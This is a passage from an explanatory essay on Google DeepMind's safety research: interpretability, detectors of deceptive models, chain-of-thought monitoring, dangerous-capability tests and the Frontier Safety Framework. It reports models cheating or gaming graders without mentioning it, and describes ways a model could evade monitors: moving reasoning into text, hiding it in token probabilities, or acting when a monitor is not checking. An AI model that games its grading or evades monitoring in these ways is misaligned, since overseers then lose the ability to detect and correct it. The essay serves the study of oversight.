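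He thought that even a partial understanding of a network would be useful. Researchers who understand one aspect of it may see that it reasons in a way likely to fail in certain situations, and red-teamers can then concentrate on those situations. Interpretability could also help human raters. If researchers know what 20% of the neurons do, a rater could see the model's answer alongside whichever of those neurons influenced it most. If a neuron that usually responds to pandemics influenced an answer about religion, the rater would have a reason to investigate.

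If researchers understood a random 20% of a model's neurons, and some piece of bad reasoning used ten neurons, the chance that they understood at least one of the ten would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The sample won't be random, because researchers tend to understand the simplest neurons first, and a model's reasoning about its overseers is unlikely to be simple.

### Networks with a known answer

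Researchers who explain how a trained network works usually have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that builds networks for which the correct explanation is known. It turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. A transformer has a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each token.

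One of their programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. Anyone can test a new interpretability tool on this network by checking whether it finds those two steps.

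Lindner and colleagues also used compiled networks to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Superposition is a major obstacle to interpretability because a single neuron can take part in several unrelated computations. Tracr normally gives each variable its own dimensions, so the researchers squeezed the variables into a smaller space and trained the compression to preserve the computation. In the compressed networks, unneeded features disappeared and less important ones overlapped, as other researchers had already seen in very small networks.

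Tracr got less use than the team had hoped. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* attributes this to the large differences between compiled networks and trained ones, a risk the team had known about from the start. A tool that works on compiled networks may still fail on trained ones, although a tool that fails on compiled networks is probably no good.

### Choosing a letter in a 70-billion-parameter model

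Most earlier work on circuits, the groups of components that produce a particular behaviour, used small networks. One well-known study used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same techniques worked on Chinchilla, which is about 600 times larger.

The researchers chose multiple-choice questions because these require a skill that only the largest Chinchilla model had. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to name the correct letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when scored on the text of the answer. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. The smaller model could identify some correct answers by their text but couldn't match them to their letters.

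The model's score for each letter is a sum of contributions from its components:

score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / s,

where each c is the contribution of one attention head or MLP and s is a scaling factor. If s stays fixed, researchers can read off how much each component directly adds to the correct letter. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads and one MLP each, or 5,200 components. Just 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, supplied 80% of the positive direct effect.

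A large contribution doesn't prove that the model depends on a component, since later layers may cancel that contribution. The researchers therefore used activation patching. They ran the model on two questions with different correct letters, say B and D, copied a component's output from the D run into the B run, and measured how far the model moved towards D. Patching all 45 components together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

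The most interesting components were heads the researchers called "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter beside the right answer and copy it to the output. They seem to find that letter partly through a feature that means roughly "the Nth item in a list". This explanation worked well on ordinary questions, but when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, it accounted for only part of what the heads did. The two components with the largest direct effects also mattered much less under patching, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain.

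The study showed that the tools work on a large model, but it covered only the final step, in which the model gives the letter of its chosen answer, on six topics where Chinchilla did well. It did not examine how the model knew which answer was right. The explanation's failure with random letters is the more worrying limit for alignment, because an explanation that holds on familiar questions but breaks on altered ones is least reliable in new situations, where a misgeneralised goal would appear.

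Compute was another obstacle, because patching every component separately would take 5,200 runs of Chinchilla for a single pair of questions. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, but the estimates are sometimes wrong. The team later found two causes of these errors and fixed them in a method called AtP*, which *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* describes as an impressively good approximation.

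### Facts and beliefs

In its Fact Finding project, the team studied how a model stores and recalls knowledge, which the Chinchilla study had left out. The researchers focused on how early MLP layers look up facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Names usually span several tokens, and neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone is enough to answer "basketball". The researchers tried to trace the lookup neuron by neuron and failed, but they ruled out some simple hypotheses and found more evidence of superposition. They also suggested that early layers are better understood as combining the tokens of a name into one representation that depends little on the text before it.

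For alignment, what a model believes matters even more than how it recalls a fact. In late 2022, some researchers hoped that a network would contain only a few truth-like features, few enough to list. They could then find the one that represents the model's own beliefs and use it to build an honest system. This appealed to them because it might work without human labels, and so also on questions where people don't know the answer.

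One leading method trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal numbers, to give a probability p to each statement S and to its negation. It minimises

[p(S) + p(not S) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(S) and p(not S)]².

The first part penalises inconsistency and the second penalises low confidence. A probe that gives a true statement 0.95 and its negation 0.05 has an error of 0.0025. A probe that tracks what a mistaken character in the prompt believes might give 0.05 and 0.95, which also has an error of 0.0025, so the formula can't distinguish it from the probe that tracks the truth.

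In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), the team proved a general version of this point and showed that it matters in practice. In one experiment, the team added one of two random words to each prompt, and the methods often learned to detect which word was present instead of whether a statement was true. The team also wanted to show that models contain many features representing other agents' beliefs, but didn't quite manage to, probably because the language model it used was too weak. The paper is therefore strong evidence against these methods, but weaker evidence against the hope that models contain few truth-like features.

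### Why networks grok

Grokking, the sudden switch from memorising to generalising, is the best-studied of the abrupt changes the team hoped to predict. It happens long after the network's scores on its training data are nearly perfect, so the team asked why the network would keep changing when those scores could barely improve.

*Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023) proposes that the network memorises its training examples quickly and learns the general rule more slowly. Memorising is less efficient than the rule because it takes larger weights to give equally confident answers. Training usually includes a pressure towards small weights, which gradually shifts the network from memorising to the rule.

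This theory makes predictions that nobody had tested. Memorising takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the rule takes the same weights however many there are. Suppose memorising takes one unit of weight per example and the rule takes 500 units in total. The rule then takes less weight than memorising for 600 examples, but more for 400. A network that has already grokked should therefore go back to memorising if researchers continue training it on a small enough dataset, and the team found that this happened.

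This succeeded as science, since the theory correctly predicted something new, but it did less for safety. By 2024 the team had concluded that the work had mostly not fulfilled their hopes, although the insights might still help to detect new capabilities. They stopped investing in the science of deep learning because other projects looked more promising. The experiments used small networks on simple tasks, where a single rule explains everything. A language model learns a huge number of skills at once, and no one understands its "rule" for deceiving people well enough to calculate when deception would become the more efficient option.

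### Cross-examining a model

Researchers can also look for misaligned reasoning without examining the network's internals, by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. If one copy of the lease assistant answers that the tenant may keep a cat, and another answers that the landlord may evict the tenant for keeping one, researchers can tell that at least one answer is wrong without reading the lease.

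The simplest form of cross-examination asks the same question several times. Sebastian Farquhar, a member of the team, led work with outside collaborators, published in *Nature* in 2024, that used this to detect made-up answers. The method groups a model's answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same claim count as one, and then calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If nine answers out of ten mean the same thing, H is about 0.33. If they split four, three, two and one, H is about 1.28, and the model is probably guessing.

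Agreement shows only that the model's answers are stable. A model that sincerely believes something false will repeat it, and so will one that has settled on a lie. The method is therefore much better at detecting careless mistakes than deceptive alignment. Harder questions might expose a lying model, because it has to keep many answers consistent without knowing what its other copies said, but a capable model could work out the same story each time. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* suggests extending consistency checks from single answers to an agent's behaviour over long periods, where a false story should be harder to maintain.

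### Train against the signal or hold it out

Shah used the term "alignment signal" for anything one of these methods might reveal about whether a model is aligned. He told Wiblin and Harris that developers should either train against the signal, by penalising the model whenever it looks bad, or hold it out of training and use it afterwards to decide whether to release the model.

He was wary of using it as a live alarm that goes off whenever a released model activates, say, its "lying circuit". If developers are worried enough to need the alarm, they should also worry that the model knows about it. Such a model might write its deceptive reasoning in an external text file to avoid using the part of the network they are watching. Wiblin compared this to people who beat a lie detector by making themselves anxious before the questions that matter.

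A made-up example shows why it matters which use developers choose. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a detector flags 90% of the deceptive models and 5% of the honest ones. Now suppose developers train against the detector and the models mostly learn to avoid it, so it flags only 30% of the deceptive ones.

| | Detector held out | After training against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models flagged | 18 | 6 |
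| Honest models flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Share of flagged models that are deceptive | 27% | 11% |
| Deceptive models missed | 2 | 14 |
| Share of unflagged models that are deceptive | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Even the good detector is wrong about most of the models it flags, because honest models are so much more common. A flag is a reason to investigate a model but doesn't prove that it is deceptive. A pass is more informative, because it lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 2% to 0.2%. After developers train against the detector, a pass lowers that chance only to 1.5%, so it loses most of its value as evidence.

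The second column shows the worst case, in which training made no model honest. If training reduced the number of deceptive models from 20 to two, an average of 1.4 would escape the weakened detector, fewer than the two that escape when developers hold it out. With three left, 2.1 would escape. Training against this detector therefore reduces the number that escape only if it makes at least 18 of the 20 models honest, and developers can't use the detector to confirm that it did.

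Holding a signal out of training doesn't protect it completely. If developers change their training method each time a model fails and stop when one passes, they slowly select for methods that produce undetectable deception as well as methods that produce honesty. No one knows how to measure the 90% either, because that requires a set of models whose honesty is already known. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that an evaluation robust to deceptive alignment would be hugely important but seems very intractable.

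Shah generally objected to live alarms, but even in 2023 he liked a Redwood Research proposal to detect when a deployed model's thoughts differ greatly from those it had in training, and then switch to a safe fallback. Wiblin asked whether a model trying to escape would wait until it could get around the detector. Shah answered that thinking about how to evade the detector might itself be unusual enough to trigger it, but agreed that this works only if the model hadn't already had such thoughts during training.

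### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has since accidentally trained against a signal. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this reasoning as well.

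Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention that it was cheating rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% reflects an equal rise in cheating, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked only the cheats the model mentioned would have concluded that the penalty was working.

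In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run, separate from any production model, and the silent cheats were still a minority. But the model cheated silently without being taught to hide anything or told that it was being watched. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa gave this run as an example of why.

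Other companies have had the same problem. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a report Anthropic published in August, includes a section on how much grading pressure had reached the chains of thought of Anthropic's models.

### From sparse autoencoders to probes

The interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating features that superposition has mixed together. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal numbers x as a sum

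x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where each d is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and each f is how strongly that concept is present. There may be many thousands of directions, but training keeps almost all the f's at zero for any given input. It does this by penalising two things, the error in reconstructing x and the amount of activity in the f's. Researchers then look at which texts activate each direction and try to give it a name.

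The team designed two improved versions, Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, which reconstructed the original numbers more accurately for the same number of active features. People who didn't know which version they were judging found the new versions' features as easy to interpret as the earlier ones. The team also released Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for every layer of two open Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, so that outside researchers could use the method.

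The autoencoder features often looked meaningful, but classifiers built on them did worse than a linear probe in a practical test the team reported in March 2025. The test was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that had not appeared in training. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the original numbers and learns the weights from labelled examples. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the results across a variety of tasks were mainly negative, and that the team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

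A probe has an advantage here because it can use everything in x, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and it learns directly from examples of what researchers want to find. That advantage disappears when there are no examples. Researchers can collect thousands of harmful requests, but not thousands of confirmed cases in which a capable model hid its real goal. The negative results therefore show that autoencoders are a poor choice for finding something already familiar. They are weaker evidence about how well autoencoders help researchers discover something unexpected, and such discovery was a large part of the original reason for looking inside models.

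Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. The team helped put them into production as a defence against misuse of Gemini. These probes are meant to detect people with harmful intentions rather than a model that might change its own reasoning, so Shah's 2023 warning applies less strongly to them.

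The team calls its new approach "pragmatic" interpretability. It chooses a safety problem first, uses whatever method works, and measures progress on a task that stands in for the problem. Model forensics, for example, investigates whether suspicious behaviour had a bad motive. In one case a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the team found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour. Anthropic does similar work by looking at what a model appeared to believe and what alternatives it had, and by rerunning the case with small changes. This work is close to the partial understanding that Shah hoped for in 2023, although it relies less on circuits than he might have expected.

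### Is interpretability worth the effort?

In 2023 a critic argued publicly against nearly every account of how interpretability would reduce the risk from AI. Part of the argument was that enough coordination between companies and governments would ensure humanity's survival, which no amount of interpretability could guarantee. The critic also thought that outsiders could do interpretability because it needs little computing power, while DeepMind could use its prestige on papers that help governments coordinate, such as its work on dangerous capability evaluations and goal misgeneralization.

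A DeepMind researcher replied that interpretability was mainly a bet on creating abilities that people could later use to build new alignment techniques. The researcher added that the critic seemed to be aiming for a very long pause in AI development, and that if so, the objections applied to almost all alignment research. The critic accepted that the bet made sense but still thought it a poor use of resources. The critic described a pause as a secondary goal, to pursue if alignment made no significant progress.

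The point about outsiders was good. The Chinchilla study needed access to a private model, but much of the other work didn't, and the team made outside research easier by releasing Gemma Scope. The contrast with coordination is less convincing. In his second 80,000 Hours interview, in December 2025, Shah said that the biggest obstacle to a global pause is that people don't agree that AI will try to take over, and that good scientific evidence would do the most to settle the question. If researchers found a model secretly working against its developers and could show how, governments would have a reason to act that arguments haven't given them.

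Nanda's expectations for interpretability have become more modest. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that he had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer hopes to reverse-engineer models completely, and now sees interpretability as one useful tool among several. That is a reasonable response to the evidence, but it also concedes something to the critics. If the aim is a moderate improvement in safety, interpretability has to be compared with every other way of getting one, and reading what the model writes takes much less effort.

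### Reading chains of thought

When the team began working on chains of thought, many researchers dismissed them as unfaithful because the written reasoning often doesn't match how the model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar agree that this happens often, but say it happens mostly on easy tasks that a model could do without writing anything. They argue that on a hard task, the model needs the written reasoning to get the answer right.

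Shah explained to 80,000 Hours why a model has to use the text it writes as working memory for a long and difficult plan. In a transformer, information passes from earlier layers to later ones and can return to an earlier layer only through a token the model has written. The longest chain of steps a model can take without writing anything down is its "opaque serial depth". In a model with 80 layers like Chinchilla, a line of reasoning can pass through at most 80 layers before part of it has to appear as text. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, the reasoning can pass through 800,000 layers, counting each layer again for every token.

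He expects the depth to stay low for economic reasons. Training chips are fast because they do many calculations in parallel, and an architecture with long hidden chains of steps would lose much of that speed in pretraining.

This shows only that the text contains the information, which could still be in a code that nobody can read. Shah had no proof that it wouldn't be. He argued that models learn to reason from an enormous amount of human writing, and that reinforcement learning is so inefficient by comparison that it is unlikely to build a new language soon. He cited work by Nanda and others, which found that reasoning training largely teaches a model when to use steps it had already learned in pretraining.

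Shah's median guess was that monitoring would remain useful for another four or five years. Many people are less optimistic. He recalled asking a conference audience about six months earlier whether it would last two years, or possibly just one, and opinions were divided.

Wiblin asked about models that feed back a whole probability distribution over possible next words instead of a single word, which might let them hide a second line of thought among the unlikely words. Shah suggested deleting everything except the two most likely words at each step and checking whether the model still performs as well and reaches the same decisions. If it does, the rest of the distribution probably held nothing important. He conceded that with enough training a model might use the probabilities in a way that no longer corresponds to words.

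The team's *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) found support for the claim that models have trouble hiding reasoning they need to write down. The team has also built an automatic rating of how readable a chain of thought is, and studied DiffusionGemma, a model that produces text differently from an ordinary transformer. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced joint research with the UK's AI Security Institute that includes monitoring models' reasoning.

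Monitoring chains of thought in deployed agents seems to break Shah's rule against live alarms. In his 2025 interview he described a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and passes suspicious cases to people, alongside security measures that give the agent as few permissions as possible. In 2023 he had worried that a model would move its deceptive reasoning out of the network and into text. The monitor covers that case because it reads the text. If a model needs long reasoning to work out how to fool the monitor, that reasoning should show up in the text too. Shah had made the same argument for anomaly detection.

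Looking inside the network can reveal deception that takes too little thought to appear in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model's internal activity suggested that it was thinking about what an automatic grader would check, while its written reasoning didn't mention this. Guessing what a grader looks for doesn't take thousands of steps, so the model didn't need to write it down.

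Models may also learn to control what they write in their chains of thought. Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than any other current model on a benchmark of how well models can do this on request. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Controlling a chain of thought on request isn't the same as doing it to deceive, but a deceptive model would need the same ability.

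Shah and Farquhar now say that a key goal of interpretability is to prepare for models without readable reasoning. Shah also liked the idea of limiting opaque serial depth, which developers can calculate for any architecture before they train a model. He thought that a company could adopt such a limit alone, but that an industry standard would be more stable because a company that gave up a better architecture by itself would face constant pressure to reverse its decision.

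## Measuring when a model could do serious harm

Critiques, monitors, short training horizons and limits on hidden reasoning all cost money, so a company needs to know which models require them. Shah told Wiblin and Harris that dangerous capability evaluations help with this decision and are "not about alignment per se". They show developers when a model could do something significantly harmful, so that the safeguards can match the danger, but they don't make the model any safer themselves.

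His example was a test of whether a model can persuade people to donate large sums to an organisation. For alignment, he wanted a test that would give warning a little before a system could plausibly take over the world if it tried. Until then, he thought it more reasonable to keep releasing models without much debate about whether they were aligned in the existential sense. Once a model could start a takeover, developers would have to settle that question before using it.

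### Capability and propensity

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind set out the reasoning in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several other organisations. They distinguished two kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do when somebody tries to make it do harm. A propensity test, which they called an alignment evaluation, measures what the model tends to do when it has the choice.

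Evaluators could test the lease assistant's capability to deceive by instructing it to write false answers and measuring how often careful tenants believe them. They could test its propensity to deceive by giving it ordinary leases with unwelcome clauses and counting how often it lies without being told to.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb for combining the two. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended. Their examples of extreme harm were tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

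The rule puts capability first because a propensity test has to cover every kind of situation in which the model might do harm, and nobody can list them all. A capability test only has to find conditions in which the model does its best. If the model still fails by a wide margin, developers don't need to measure its propensity to do harm.

But harm also depends on things outside the model. A model that is mediocre at hacking becomes more dangerous when someone runs ten thousand copies of it or connects it to better tools. Evaluators also test only for threats that somebody has thought of.

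### From a threat to a decision

Evaluators start with a threat and work back to tasks. One such threat is self-proliferation, in which a model copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control. The model would have to get money, rent a server, install its own weights there and start the copy. Evaluators can turn each step into a task whose result a computer can check, such as whether a working model responds from the new server. They also record how far the model gets when it fails.

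Evaluators then try to get the best performance the model is capable of, which is called elicitation. They give it suitable tools, try different prompts, allow it more computation and sometimes train it on similar tasks. They don't count a refusal as inability, since an attacker may find a way round it. They also need to run each test many times because, as with Sparrow's rules, an attack that rarely works will probably succeed if the attacker can keep trying.

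A dangerous model can look safe if testers fail to elicit its full capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for conservative tests because other people may put significantly more effort into eliciting a capability than Google puts into assessing it. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google doesn't expect outsiders to try much harder than its own staff.

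Next, evaluators set an alert level somewhat below the performance they consider dangerous, and the company decides what it will do if a model reaches that level. The company should decide early, because once it has a finished model and a competitor is about to release one, it will have strong reasons to judge a result less alarming than it would have a year before.

### The first results

By the time of Shah's 2023 interview, DeepMind had tried such tests on its own models, though not on GPT-4, and no model had passed very convincingly. Wiblin suggested that the models could partly do some of the tasks with human help. Shah agreed and said that ARC Evals, later renamed METR, had found roughly the same.

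The models did many impressive things but also made mistakes that no person would make. In one test, some smaller models had to avoid using a particular word. They wrote excellent reasoning about why to avoid it and what to say instead, then used the word anyway. Shah attributed this to transformers' strong tendency to copy text, and didn't expect even GPT-3 to fail in the same way. Such a failure offers little lasting protection, because the model has already worked out what to do and only has to do it more reliably.

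In March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues published a fuller set of tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning, which covers an agent's ability to reason about its own software and change it.

In the persuasion tests, the model chatted with paid participants. Depending on the test, it tried to get them to like it, click on a suspicious link, give money to charity or believe something false. In the cybersecurity tests, the model attempted "capture the flag" exercises, where it had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

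The self-proliferation tests included a useful way to measure how far a failing model is from success. When the model gets stuck, a human expert chooses among several next steps that the model itself has proposed. Choosing one step out of N supplies

log₂ N

bits of information. If the model needs an expert to pick one of eight options on two occasions, it has received 3 + 3 = 6 bits of help. If only one option in eight would have worked each time, the model had about one chance in 64 of getting through both steps alone. An evaluator who just ran the complete task would need hundreds of attempts to measure a success rate that low, and would otherwise record a zero.

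Phuong and colleagues found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. The models were most advanced at persuasion and deception. They could solve basic hacking exercises but not hard ones. They failed most of the self-proliferation tasks but came close on many of them.

Eight professional forecasters also predicted when models would do well on the tests, with estimates ranging from 2025 to 2029 depending on the capability. Those dates were not too early for hacking, at least, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in 2026. The persuasion results are harder to interpret because a volunteer who chats with a bot for an hour has less to lose than someone deciding how to vote or whether to hand over a password, and spends less time with the model than a regular user would.

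### How far below danger to set the alert

An alert level is useful only if a model can't go from below it to the danger level between two tests. Suppose evaluators consider a model dangerous once it completes 70% of a set of attack tasks. Its successors improve by 5 percentage points a month, the evaluators test every three months, and a test can give a score that is 5 points too low. The alert must then be

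5 × 3 + 5 = 20 points

below the danger level, at 50%. A model that scores just under 50% may really be at 55%, and three months later its successor could reach 70%.

If progress becomes three times as fast, the margin has to be

15 × 3 + 5 = 50 points,

so the alert drops to 20%. Evaluators could bring the margin back to 20 points by testing every month instead.

Neither calculation includes time to respond. If new safeguards take two months to build, the margin grows to 30 points at the slower pace and 80 points at the faster one. An 80-point margin is impossible when danger starts at 70%. The company would then have to test more often, build the safeguards before any alert, or slow down.

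An error of 5 points is also optimistic for many tests. With 100 independent tasks and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone makes the score more than 5 points too low about one time in six. With 12 tasks, the typical error is about 14 points. If an attacker can elicit more from the model than the evaluators did, that gap adds to the error. The method also depends on the gradual progress assumption, since a large enough jump in capability between two tests would exceed any margin.

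### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind made this procedure company policy in May 2024, when it published the first Frontier Safety Framework. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists four risk areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine-learning research and development. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

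The second version, released in February 2025, covered a danger closer to the alignment team's concerns: deceptive models that might one day trick people into giving up control. It included new techniques to deal with such models, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). That September, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version with more risk areas and a more detailed way of assessing them. The current version, 3.1, followed on 17 April 2026.

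The current framework defines "critical capability levels". Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main routes that Google DeepMind can foresee. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels", where the harm could be significant but not severe. The table lists every level except the tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights from theft, where higher numbers mean stronger protection.

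| Area | What a model at this level can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Give people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm at a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm at a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | 2+ |
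| AI research, acceleration | Has already helped AI progress accelerate substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | 4 |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Use details of its setting and get round basic oversight well enough that nobody can rule out its significantly undermining human control | None specified |

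When a model reaches the alert threshold for a critical level, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to that level and draws up a response plan, which will usually involve safeguards. But if the company thinks the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it can raise the alert threshold instead. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also makes it simple for the company to dismiss an inconvenient alert.

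Before the company releases a model that has reached a critical level, it needs a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the critical level concerns AI research, the company also needs a safety case before high-risk internal use. It can continue to develop the model without one, though the security requirements still apply. This leaves a gap, because a model could be dangerous while still in development, and the 2023 plan counted on catching problems during training.

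A model reaches the first AI research level only after it has helped to speed up AI progress, and by then the safety margins for every other alert may be too small. Google DeepMind partly allows for this. It may test more often or change its alert thresholds if the rate of progress makes the safety margin inadequate, and it can use information about its own research as well as test scores.

The company may also treat the marginal risk of a release as low if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. The marginal risk may indeed be low for each release on its own, but if two companies reason this way about each other's models, both can release something that neither would have released alone. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of its safeguards have much less social value if the rest of the industry doesn't adopt them.

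A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this version an improvement, particularly for its tracked levels and the new 2+ security standard. It criticises the thin section on governance and the continued reliance on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The criticism is fair, because most of the difficult cases depend on terms such as "substantially" and "acceptable", whose meaning Google DeepMind decides.

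### Tests for stealth and situational awareness

Most of the framework's levels concern people who misuse a model. The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness is the closest to Shah's 2023 question about a system that could take over if it tried. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Phuong and colleagues including Krakovna and Shah, describes tests of the abilities a model would need for scheming. Scheming means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal the model's developers didn't intend.

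Five tests measure stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get round it. In one, the model has to work out from past records when a monitor checks its work, then act when the monitor isn't checking. Eleven more tests measure whether the model can learn about itself and its surroundings and use what it learns to reach a goal. The evaluators tell the model what to achieve, so the tests measure only its ability to scheme and not how likely it is to do so.

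The researchers use the results in what they call a scheming inability safety case. Its main premise is that real scheming is harder than these tests, since a model would have to do similar things over a long period, without instructions and against better defences. If a model can't pass these tests, it almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming. None of the frontier models they tested had worrying levels of either ability.

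Unlike arguments based on good behaviour, this argument works even if the model is misaligned. But it depends on the tests covering skills that every serious scheme requires. For example, a model that can't work out when a monitor is active might still put a subtle flaw in code if nobody checks for that kind of flaw. To refute the safety case, a critic would have to find a dangerous plan that the model can carry out without the abilities it failed to show.

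The argument also no longer holds once a model passes the tests. Passing doesn't mean the model is scheming, but developers then need another reason to think it is safe. Under version 3.1, a model at this level triggers periodic assessments of its capabilities, its alignment and the defences against it, including for high-risk uses inside Google. If the internal risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

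### Gemini's alerts and the dispute over Gemini 3 Pro

Google's models began to reach alert thresholds in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the threshold for cyberattacks, although Google concluded that it hadn't reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached the same alert threshold. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the original set of cybersecurity tests. Google had built a harder set of 13 challenges by then, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish.

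The first set of tests no longer distinguished a strong hacker from a dangerous one, so the evaluators needed harder tests. But a test on which every score is zero doesn't show how quickly models are improving, which evaluators need to know to set a margin. Partial scores or the expert-help measure from 2024 would be more useful here than the number of challenges completed.

On the tests for scheming abilities, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro at stealth. It was better at situational awareness, and almost always solved three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google reported that the model remained below the alert threshold.

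Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, found Google's report on these tests highly frustrating because, in his view, it repeatedly withheld key information or made it hard to understand. He didn't think Gemini 3 Pro posed the kind of severe risk the framework covers, but he was concerned about whether outsiders could tell. If a company reports that a model stayed below an alert threshold, readers need to know where the threshold is, how many tasks the score is based on and how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed.

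Shah's interview with 80,000 Hours the following month partly answers such complaints. He trusted Google's statements about its plans more than other companies' because Google is so careful about what it says it will do. Critics had called the first framework weak because it never used the word "commit". Shah thought the framework gave the public a more accurate idea of what the company would do than Anthropic's early safety policy, which made strong promises that Anthropic later softened.

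He didn't expect outsiders to rely on trust alone. He favoured independent evaluators with reasonable access to a company, who could study the details at length and then publish a report, probably with some parts removed. He was less sure that this was politically possible. As a substitute, he liked detailed public scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on how well they guard against severe risks. This supports Mowshowitz's main point more than it rebuts it, because scorecards can only cover what companies disclose, and outsiders can't check a test result using a company's promises about future conduct, even if those promises are accurate.

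Google published more about its next generation of models in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which has separate sections on elicitation and on independent testing for chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

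That finding is reassuring about the present but gives little warning. Automating part of a process often does little to speed up the whole, because people still have to do the rest. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the project takes 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If AI then makes the other half ten times faster too, the total speed-up rises to ten times. Evaluators should therefore track how much of the work still depends on people, as well as the overall pace.

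Dragan and Popa also reported on Argon's propensities. It didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. On balance, the results are encouraging, but relying on them assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere.

### Tests and launches

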